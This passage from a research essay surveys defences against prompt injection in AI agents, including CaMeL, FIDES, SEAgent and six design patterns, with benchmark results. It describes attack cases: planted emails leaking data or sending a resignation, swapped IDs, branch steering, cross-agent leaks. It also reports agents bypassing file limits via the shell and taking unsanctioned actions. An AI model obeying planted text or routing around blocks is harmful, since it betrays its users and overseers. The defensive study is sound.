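If the stranger had asked for a payment in the email, the model would have had no tool to make it. The fourth step is safe only because the email is no longer in the model's context. Joe also has to supply the account number himself or pick it from a list, because if the assistant copied it from the email, the stranger would be choosing it.

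The runtime has to identify who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult with email because senders can forge addresses and a manager may forward a stranger's message. The summary can also leak information, as Copilot's output did in the EchoLeak attack. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, therefore treats showing text to the user as an action with its own rule.

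The privilege-drop rule also prevents a lot of useful work. A stranger has no right to send mail as joe, so the assistant couldn't answer a new customer after reading the customer's question. Many designs relax the rule by using untrusted text as information for an action but not to decide which action to take.

### What six design patterns forbid

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They recommend building agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks and describe six ways to restrict them.

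| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't read the results of its actions, and chooses them from a fixed list | As a malicious user, choose any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | Tool results can't change which actions the agent takes | Alter the text of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A model reading one document can't take harmful actions or affect how the agent reads other documents | Get that document wrongly classed as an invoice |
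| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Tamper with a draft reply |
| Code then execute | Untrusted data can't change the program that the model wrote for the task | Alter the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The user's original wording can't reach the step that writes the answer | As a malicious user, influence which database query runs |

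Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under "plan then execute", the model commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. A malicious calendar invitation can't add another recipient, but it can change what the boss receives.

How much usefulness an agent loses when untrusted text is kept out of its decisions depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because a stranger's text should rarely decide which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because a model that can't read the query results can't detect that they are incomplete and try another query.

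### A task traced through CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", combines several of these patterns. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published it in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of a CaMeL plan, for a user who wants to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at three o'clock. CaMeL handles such a task as follows:

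1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and has to return an email address. If one of the messages contains instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can't add a step to the program.
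4. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the messages it came from. The planning model never reads the address.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels on the recipient and the text against a policy for the sending tool, and then allows or refuses the call.

A stranger who can post in the channel could post a false address for Bob. The program wouldn't change, but the quarantined model might return the stranger's address. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would stop the message. It would also stop the message if the address were correct, because the label shows only where the address came from.

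CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are closer to the provenance labels that Rajani and colleagues proposed for ordinary programs than to Hardy's unforgeable references. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places CaMeL in the tradition of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel systems, and 35 attacker goals. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers consider this outside the problem they set out to solve. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for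 word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

Other researchers have since re-run CaMeL and found equally strong security, but it left many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version on all of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. In November, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new cases because a recent model had resisted every attack in a selection of the original cases.

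| Re-run of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All AgentDojo tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
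| New cases from November | 2.5% | 27.5% |

With the policies off, CaMeL still keeps the planning model away from untrusted text, and this alone stopped nearly all the banking attacks. Turning the policies on stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The benchmark may understate how much the policies help. In 97 of its 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs an action the user's task would never include, so a fixed plan defeats it without any labels.

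Other defences completed more tasks than CaMeL. The system that *SecureClaw* proposes completed 59 of the 97 tasks, although CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in that comparison. On the new cases from November, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence. One injection detector reduced this to 7.5% while completing 90% of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 40 cases. If so, CaMeL would have let one attack through and the detector three.

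AgentDojo's attacks are also now too weak to show how much CaMeL helps the newest models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark for groups of agents. They ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 without CaMeL and none succeeded, but they warn that stronger attacks might.

It is better to test a defence against an attacker who can practise against it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for one defence that checks actions outside the model. The attack success rate stayed low, at 2.6% with the adaptive attack and 4.2% before it. By contrast, adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated most model-based defences. The 2026 paper's results are preliminary, and it leaves a similar test of CaMeL for future work.

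### Plans written before the agent has seen anything

When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran agents under CaMeL, most failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can do only what its program already provides for. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

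Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo.

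Foerster and colleagues report that a leading model kept up to 57% of its performance with CaMeL when allowed five attempts at each task. Of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL, it completed 62 with CaMeL within five attempts, and only 31 on the first.

### Labels that disappear between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. CaMeL protected each agent individually, and the coordinating agent kept to its plan, but its message to a notification agent included the summary with the planted instruction. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as the user's request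 and sent the data to the outsider as well.

The solution splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model can read. The other contains values from tools, which keep their labels and are hidden from the planning model. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. All the remaining successes depended on the lack of this separation, and no attack succeeded with the new messages. The change lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

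### SEAgent's rules for tools and agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which controls how information flows without requiring the agent to plan everything in advance. SEAgent is based on mandatory access control, in which a system enforces central rules that the programs it controls can't override.

SEAgent gives each tool five labels. Three describe what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. The other two describe whether its results are trusted or unfiltered, and whether they are general or personal. Agents and databases have labels too. SEAgent records each exchange as a link in a graph and checks the graph for forbidden paths before a tool runs.

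Suppose a text message tells a user's messaging agent to have the settings agent uninstall an app. The settings agent trusts the messaging agent and tries to uninstall it. SEAgent detects a path from unfiltered outside content, through both agents, to a sensitive tool, and blocks the call. A rule can also make SEAgent ask the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, so a missing rule can let a harmful call through. ScopeGate instead refuses any tool that its policy doesn't mention.

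On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, where some kinds of attack succeeded up to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues tested attacks by one agent on another only through case studies, such as one in which a malicious browsing agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

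On API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but worse on tasks that needed two (71.34% correct, compared with 79.27%). It wrongly blocked two tasks. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component, average accuracy fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50%.

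Ji and colleagues don't report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed, so it is hard to compare how much SEAgent and CaMeL reduce an agent's ability to do legitimate work. SEAgent's main rule would prevent an agent from paying a bill after reading it in an outside email, even if the bill were genuine. A benchmark with few tasks of that kind would understate how much legitimate work the rule blocks.

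### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has begun to offer developers a similar design, called FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it on 20 May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. FIDES gives each piece of content an integrity label, such as "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, such as "private".

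In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can submit. One report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and publish it in a comment. If this untrusted text stays in the model's context, the model may follow the instruction and read the file. The framework then labels the session private as well as untrusted, and blocks public comments. It would also block changes to any file, because the session contains untrusted text. By default, however, FIDES hides the report from the main model, which can send questions about it to a quarantined model.

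The main model in FIDES chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to what it finds in a way that CaMeL's fixed program can't. Because of this step-by-step approach, Foerster and colleagues' version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an unprotected agent in their tests on computer use, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental versions for GitHub's command-line coding agent and for GitHub's server that connects agents to code. It also shows how labels can prevent a leak when nobody is attacking. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply that draws on both can go only to people who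 may read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, he would be in both sets and the agent could reply on its own.

### Changing the values inside a permitted action

A fixed plan controls which actions an agent takes, but untrusted text can still supply the details of those actions. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL with a smart-home agent. The owner asks the agent to let his daughter in and says her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and grant access to the person with that ID. An attacker who can add text to the message substitutes another ID, and the agent lets the wrong person in. SEAgent's rule for outside content could stop this, but if it treated such messages as unfiltered, it would block the daughter too.

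Attacks of this kind are a large share of those that other defences don't stop. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes 14 of the remaining attacks, or 78%, in its tests of limits on delegated authority to malicious actions of the same type as the legitimate task. Checking the actual value, for example against a list of people who may enter the house, can catch some of them.

Foerster and colleagues found a related problem, which they call branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and having a second model check the first model's answer, but some attacks got past each defence. They argue that the attacker can use only actions that are already in the plan. They also expect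 a bank transfer to be harder to manipulate than a cookie notice, because the attacker would have to deceive the agent several times in a coordinated way.

Garby and colleagues argue that no system that works by tracking sources can stop some of these attacks. If a user tells an agent to pay whatever a file specifies, and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent is still doing what the user asked when it pays. To stop the payment, the system would have to refuse all such files or judge whether the text looks suspicious, and that judgement would again depend on a model. They point out that CaMeL, FIDES and two other systems all failed on the same few cases.

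### When labels block too much

Labels spread because anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. In *SPA*, a single untrusted value blocks a call if the tool requires trusted values. In FIDES, one bug report makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the context. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too cautious and is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire.

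The drawback shown by the banking re-runs also affects systems other than CaMeL. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that uses a programming language's checks to restrict an agent. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of 21 chat tasks without policies and eight with them, while CaMeL completed seven with policies. Its designers say that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggest asking the user in those cases. This is reasonable if the requests are rare enough that people keep reading them.

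A system can also limit the spread of untrusted data by having a separate agent read it. In the dual LLM pattern, the reading agent has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets it keep its tools but restricts its tool calls once it has read untrusted data. If the main agent inspects the result, the same restrictions apply to it.

Garby and colleagues let the planning model make explicit exceptions, which they call endorsements. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the program can include a statement that the payment tool may use that file's contents. The planning model writes the endorsement before any file has influenced it, so an attacker can't request one. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. With another model, removing endorsements reduced the agent's total from 36 to 30.

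Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against this agent across three models. In both cases, the program had endorsed a payment file that the attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a careless planning model could endorse too much, and suggest that the surrounding software restrict what the model may endorse.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can also fail to spread when a program reveals information by not doing something. Suppose a program starts with the answer "rich" and changes it only if the customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the answer stays "rich" and CaMeL's interpreter never labels it secret, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. An outsider can't easily exploit this, because the planning model writes the program before reading any outside text, but CaMeL's labels still aren't a complete guarantee.

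*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already criticised CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexibility makes such guarantees difficult, and recommended a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built one and used the proof checker Lean to prove that, in any program without endorsements, untrusted input can affect trusted results only by preventing the program from finishing.

Untrusted text can also influence decisions through the model itself, for example when something the model read earlier affects a much later decision. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which looks for these connections in the record of a finished run. On a benchmark built by its designers, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a measure that accounts for both missed connections and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Because it analyzes a run only after the run ends, NeuroTaint can help an investigator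 but can't block a call.

### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may accept. To connect a new server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the format of each tool's results, write code that passes labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. The version of FIDES that Microsoft released in May treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. Forgetting a label therefore removes protection without any visible fault, much like forgetting the caller check in a VPN helper.

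Even a deliberate label can be wrong. Microsoft's GitHub labels mark everything in a private repository as trusted, although an employee may have pasted in text from a stranger. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose SEAgent's labels and a person correct them. Both tasks that SEAgent wrongly blocked involved Wikipedia, which was labelled unfiltered. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment would label it trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and in these tasks the agent went on to record health data or register an appointment.

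Ji and colleagues reply that fixed labels are predictable and easy to audit, and they expect future models to write more of them automatically. Microsoft proposes inferring labels from descriptions that many tools already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. This saves work, but the protection then depends on whoever wrote the descriptions. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add labels gradually. If a check needs a label that nobody has supplied and the system can't establish one, the check fails and the call doesn't go ahead, so a forgotten label causes an error that the developer will notice.

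Nikolaou and colleagues try to make policies easier to write and reduce wasted work. A language model translates a written rule, such as "isolating a computer from the network requires approval", into formal logic. Their software then checks CaMeL's whole program before any of it runs. If the program could isolate a computer without approval, the software gives the planning model an example of how this could happen, and the model can add the missing step. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the isolation step, after doing the work that came before. The check is conservative about loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

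## Does the argument from VPN helpers to AI agents hold?

The case for applying the VPN lessons to agents rests on four premises:

1. Both systems have a part with more authority than the source of its requests.
2. VPN helpers did harm because they acted on requests without deciding whether those requests were permitted.
3. Agent runtimes often do the same.
4. The remedies that worked for VPN clients will work for agents for the same reason.

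If all four premises are true, agent developers already know most of what they need to do. The first three are roughly right, but the fourth, about remedies, is true only of some agents.

### More authority than the source of the request

A VPN helper has system rights that its interface lacks, whereas an agent on a user's laptop usually has only that user's rights. An attacker may therefore seem to have no privilege boundary to cross, which would make the comparison fail.

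This objection holds for joe but not for others whose text reaches the model. A stranger who emails joe has no right to read his files or spend his money, but the runtime can do both. The premise is therefore true, whether we call the model or the runtime the deputy, if we count anyone whose text can shape a tool call as a source of the request. An agent's checks then have to protect joe from strangers, whereas a VPN helper's checks protect the machine from joe's programs.

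### Acting without deciding

Some VPN helpers decided whether to act on a request. NordVPN's filter searched each file for forbidden options, and Cato's Windows service checked the caller's certificate. Only a few, such as IPVanish's, ran whatever program the request named.

The NordVPN and Cato checks, though, tested whether a file lacked four option names and whether a caller was genuine, not whether an ordinary user should be allowed to choose what happens with system rights. OpenVPN's folder rule is an exception. It did check whether the user could load a given file, but it sometimes gave the wrong answer. That is an ordinary bug, and a developer who accepts this whole argument could still introduce it.

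### What agent runtimes check

Mellafe Zuvic found that three toolkits for building agents don't check the values in a tool call by default. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three finished products, all coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell didn't. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked it. In 45 runs across the three products, an agent started a second agent to help it, and every time the second agent had the same access outside the project folder as the first.

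The shell got past the limit in all three products only when the tester had switched protections off. By default, Codex CLI uses an operating-system sandbox and Claude Code prompts the user for approval. Both can also have a model review actions, and when Li and colleagues made those reviewers fail in various ways, the products blocked the action every time. So these runtimes do make decisions, but a sandbox restricts which files an agent can reach without checking whether a particular use of them is acceptable, and users accept nearly all of Claude Code's prompts. "Often" seems fair, although nobody has surveyed enough products to say how often.

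The VPN cases may also direct attention to the wrong fault. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and other institutions, classifies eleven real attacks on agents by the principles they violated. All eleven involved information going somewhere it shouldn't, but only three involved a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every request is checked. In one attack, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown sites, but not for a common network-testing command, and a planted instruction got it to leak secret keys with that command. The eleven cases aren't a random sample, but a developer who learned only from VPN helpers would look for missing checks and could overlook leaks through permitted actions.

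### Agents as operating systems

Li and colleagues make a broader case for borrowing old protections. They argue that an agent is already an operating system because it manages files, starts programs, uses the network and keeps records between sessions. Agents gained these functions in about three years, without the protections that operating systems developed over five decades. "Ring 0" in the paper's title is the most privileged mode of a processor, normally reserved for the core of the operating system. It refers to their claim that anything the model outputs runs with the user's full authority by default.

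They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in agents. They concluded that:

- 11 had carried over with essentially the same meaning;
- 26 existed but depended on the model's obedience, or on a check that another route avoids;
- 14 worked differently; and
- 65 were missing.

Starting from textbooks instead of known attacks can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. For example, an operating system has a clock that ordinary programs can't set, but an agent may learn the time from text. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs, which could matter to an agent told not to release software before a certain date. But a false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock.

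Li and colleagues judge defences by three conditions that James Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every access. It must be impossible to bypass, protected from changes by the programs it governs, and simple enough to verify. A rule written in the model's prompt fails all three. This is a good argument for putting checks in the runtime, and it is consistent with experience from VPN clients.

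The count of 65 missing mechanisms is less informative than it looks, because lacking a tool to repair damaged files counts as much as lacking any separation between privileges. An agent also runs on an operating system, which can supply some of the missing mechanisms, such as memory limits. Li and colleagues reached 84 of their verdicts by analysing documentation and design alone. They tested 25 mechanisms in experiments, which confirmed 16 verdicts, refined seven and changed two, but they used only one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and didn't measure how often attacks succeed. The paper is therefore good evidence that agents lack protections, but much weaker evidence that adding them would stop attacks.

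The argument also leaves out the hardest part, because Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor and exclude it from their study. They call indirect prompt injection a classical attack that only the missing mechanism is needed to stop. That mechanism is a set of rules under which an email or a file can't authorise an action by itself. Such rules are hard to write because users often want an email to lead to an action. Li and colleagues also list five problems for which no operating-system defence transfers directly, including an activity log that the agent can rewrite and error messages that reach the model as ordinary text.

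### Permitted requests and wanted requests

A well-designed VPN helper accepts only a short list of requests. It can check whether joe is allowed to make each one, so it never has to infer what joe intends.

This standard does much less to protect joe from his own agent. Joe is allowed to pay bills, delete his mail and resign from his job. If a stranger's email leads the agent to do any of these things, the agent is still acting within joe's rights. To stop it, the runtime would have to check whether joe wanted the action, which the VPN remedies never required.

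Joe's instructions often won't settle which permissions the agent needs, either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable, or who may see the traveller's identity documents. Even a precise goal may not determine the permissions, because an agent can choose among plans that need different ones (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). A phone app's developer can list its permissions at installation because the app does a fixed set of tasks, but nobody can write that list for an agent whose user makes up the task in conversation.

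Some researchers try to build the list anew for each task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a system that combines the user's request with workflow instructions, tool descriptions and the state of the computer. Each source controls only certain values, and permissions can only get narrower. For instance, a document could supply the text for a summary but couldn't determine who receives the summary.

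*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines intent as what the user's request expresses, because software can't observe a mental state. Its design permits only the part of the interpreted request that fixed rules also allow. That is sensible, but a classifier or parser still has to interpret the request, and the runtime will reliably enforce any misreading.

Such errors can be hard to notice. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that two agents can produce the same harmless result even when only one stayed within its authority. For example, both might book the right train, but one might have read joe's medical letters to find the date.

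### Whether models are "inherently confusable"

David C's more basic objection is that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because it only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers therefore have no faulty rule to correct, as they would in a parser. He contrasts this with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and is now rare because developers found a fix that removes the cause. OpenAI has also written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

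Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove the point. A model converts trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same kind of numerical representation. Suppose an observer has to guess from a representation which source it came from, and the two sources are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

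½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the best guess is wrong 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only if TV is 1.

The overlap is obvious for single words, because "send" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. But the model then combines each word with its context, and Pant and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that these later representations also overlap. They argue separately that finite training can't cover the endless ways of encoding the same content.

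Their result is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail. A nonzero error rate can still be tiny, and the success rates of published attacks on leading models have fallen substantially. "Inherently confusable" is therefore a fair description if it means that nobody can rule out confusion, but misleading if it suggests that all models are about equally easy to confuse.

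### Fixing the runtime instead

Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which a separate program decides on tool calls. This leaves room for the main reply to David C, which is that the runtime is ordinary code, so developers can fix it even if they can't fix the model. He partly makes this reply himself when he recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the runtime to the core of an operating system, which has to handle any request from a hostile program safely.

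*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* offers some support for the argument. Progent, the defence that held up against the paper's adaptive attack, checks each tool call against a set of rules. It cut the success rate of standard attacks to about a sixth of its original level, but also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, used a weak model and a single adaptive attack, and didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions.

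Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement may be true or false, and if the agent can't verify it, the two cases look the same. The agent must then pay with the same probability, q, in both. It pays a fraudster with probability q and refuses a genuine claimant with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to

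q + (1 − q) = 1

A stricter policy reduces one error and increases the other by the same amount. This is true for the runtime as well as the model, because ordinary code can't distinguish the two emails either. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this applies only while the claim is impossible to verify. If the runtime can look up the approval in the company's finance system, it can tell the two cases apart. How much ordinary code can help an agent therefore depends on how many of the agent's decisions can be checked against a trustworthy record.

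OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker whom customers sometimes deceive. The employer doesn't expect the worker to detect every lie, so its computer systems limit how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the same job would need. The worker is a better analogy for the model than a VPN interface is, because an interface can't be persuaded. The remedy is still similar, since the runtime has to limit what the model can do.

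### An agent that reads one calendar

Suppose joe has an agent that only answers questions about his work calendar. Its only tool lists the events between two dates. The tool has no field for a calendar name, much as Baig and colleagues removed the hotel identifier from theirs. The tool's credential can read only this calendar. The agent has no shell, and the runtime shows its answers to joe as plain text.

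Anyone who can send joe an invitation can add text to the model's input. But even if the model follows every instruction in that text, the worst tool call it can make is to read more of joe's calendar. The VPN remedies work here, as they do in a VPN client, because the agent can make only a few kinds of request, joe is entitled to all of them, and the runtime doesn't need to infer his intent.

LaunchSafe describes a similar task in which the agent had more tools. The user asked how many appointments were on a certain day, and one calendar entry contained an instruction to email a security code to an outsider. The model ignored the instruction and answered the question. No attack succeeded in this group of office tasks, even without Progent, although the agent could carry out three of the six planted goals when asked directly. The agent's safety depended on how the model happened to behave,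 which joe's calendar agent doesn't need to rely on.

A calendar invitation could still lead Joe's agent to tell him something false, such as that a meeting has moved or that he should phone a particular number. No check on tool calls prevents this, because the harm comes from the text of the answer, but Joe can look at the calendar himself.

### An agent that manages an inbox

Suppose Joe gives an agent access to his whole inbox and asks it to deal with his mail while he is away. It can read, reply to, forward and delete emails, and accept meetings. Joe does all of these things every day, and an action that is right for one email may be wrong for the next.

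In an OpenAI demonstration described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, a planted email led an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had wanted an out-of-office reply. A check on whether the user was allowed to email the chief executive would have passed. Ordinary code could have stopped the message by allowing only drafts, but someone would have had to set that limit for the task.

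Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested email assistants on 4,200 pairs of messages. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still sent an email about half the time, and a version trained to resist prompt injection did so more than 85% of the time. In another test, an automated attacker that kept revising its emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails.

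These results weaken the case for the VPN remedies less than they appear to, because the assistant had access to the sending tool throughout. If joe presses a "summarise" button, the runtime can withhold that tool, and the model then can't send anything, however persuasive an email is.

There is no such button for "deal with my mail". In another experiment, a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorised, such as opening a support ticket, and one the user hadn't, to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent them 12% of the time and the other two never did. A runtime could enforce that rule by checking the recipient's address, which would stop the remaining 12%, but joe would then have to approve every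 reply to a customer during his holiday.

Other rules inconvenience joe less. The runtime could let the agent accept meetings only when he is free, reply only to people who wrote first, and move mail to a folder instead of deleting it. None of these rules would stop a reply offering a customer a discount joe would never have agreed to, because the tool and the recipient are correct and only the content is wrong.

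For decisions like this one, joe depends partly on the model's judgement, which can improve. In 300 scenarios where a user had delegated certain kinds of request, three models carried out requests outside that scope 29.9% to 36.2% of the time. After they saw earlier examples of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for the other two. A VPN helper's safety never depends on its interface's judgement. The VPN remedies therefore apply to the inbox agent only where joe or his employer can specify the limits in advance.

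### A front end that pursues a goal

A VPN interface has no aims, so it makes an unexpected request only if it has a bug or someone has tampered with it. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records agents taking unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, with some safety filters switched off.

This is a smaller problem for the VPN analogy than it may seem. A good helper is already built as though an attacker controlled its interface, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same standard to agents, whether a forbidden action results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own objectives. The difference is how often the checks are tested. One flaw in OpenVPN's helper had existed since the first version that included the helper, and it did little harm while nobody looked for it. An agent that is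 refused may try another route during ordinary work, so its developers can't count on a flaw staying unnoticed.

An agent may take an unsanctioned action that no outside text prompted. Some defences against prompt injection, such as CaMeL's labels and rules that withdraw tools after the model reads a stranger's email, respond only to outside text, so they would not catch it. Limits on which tools the agent has, or on the values in each call, apply whatever the cause.
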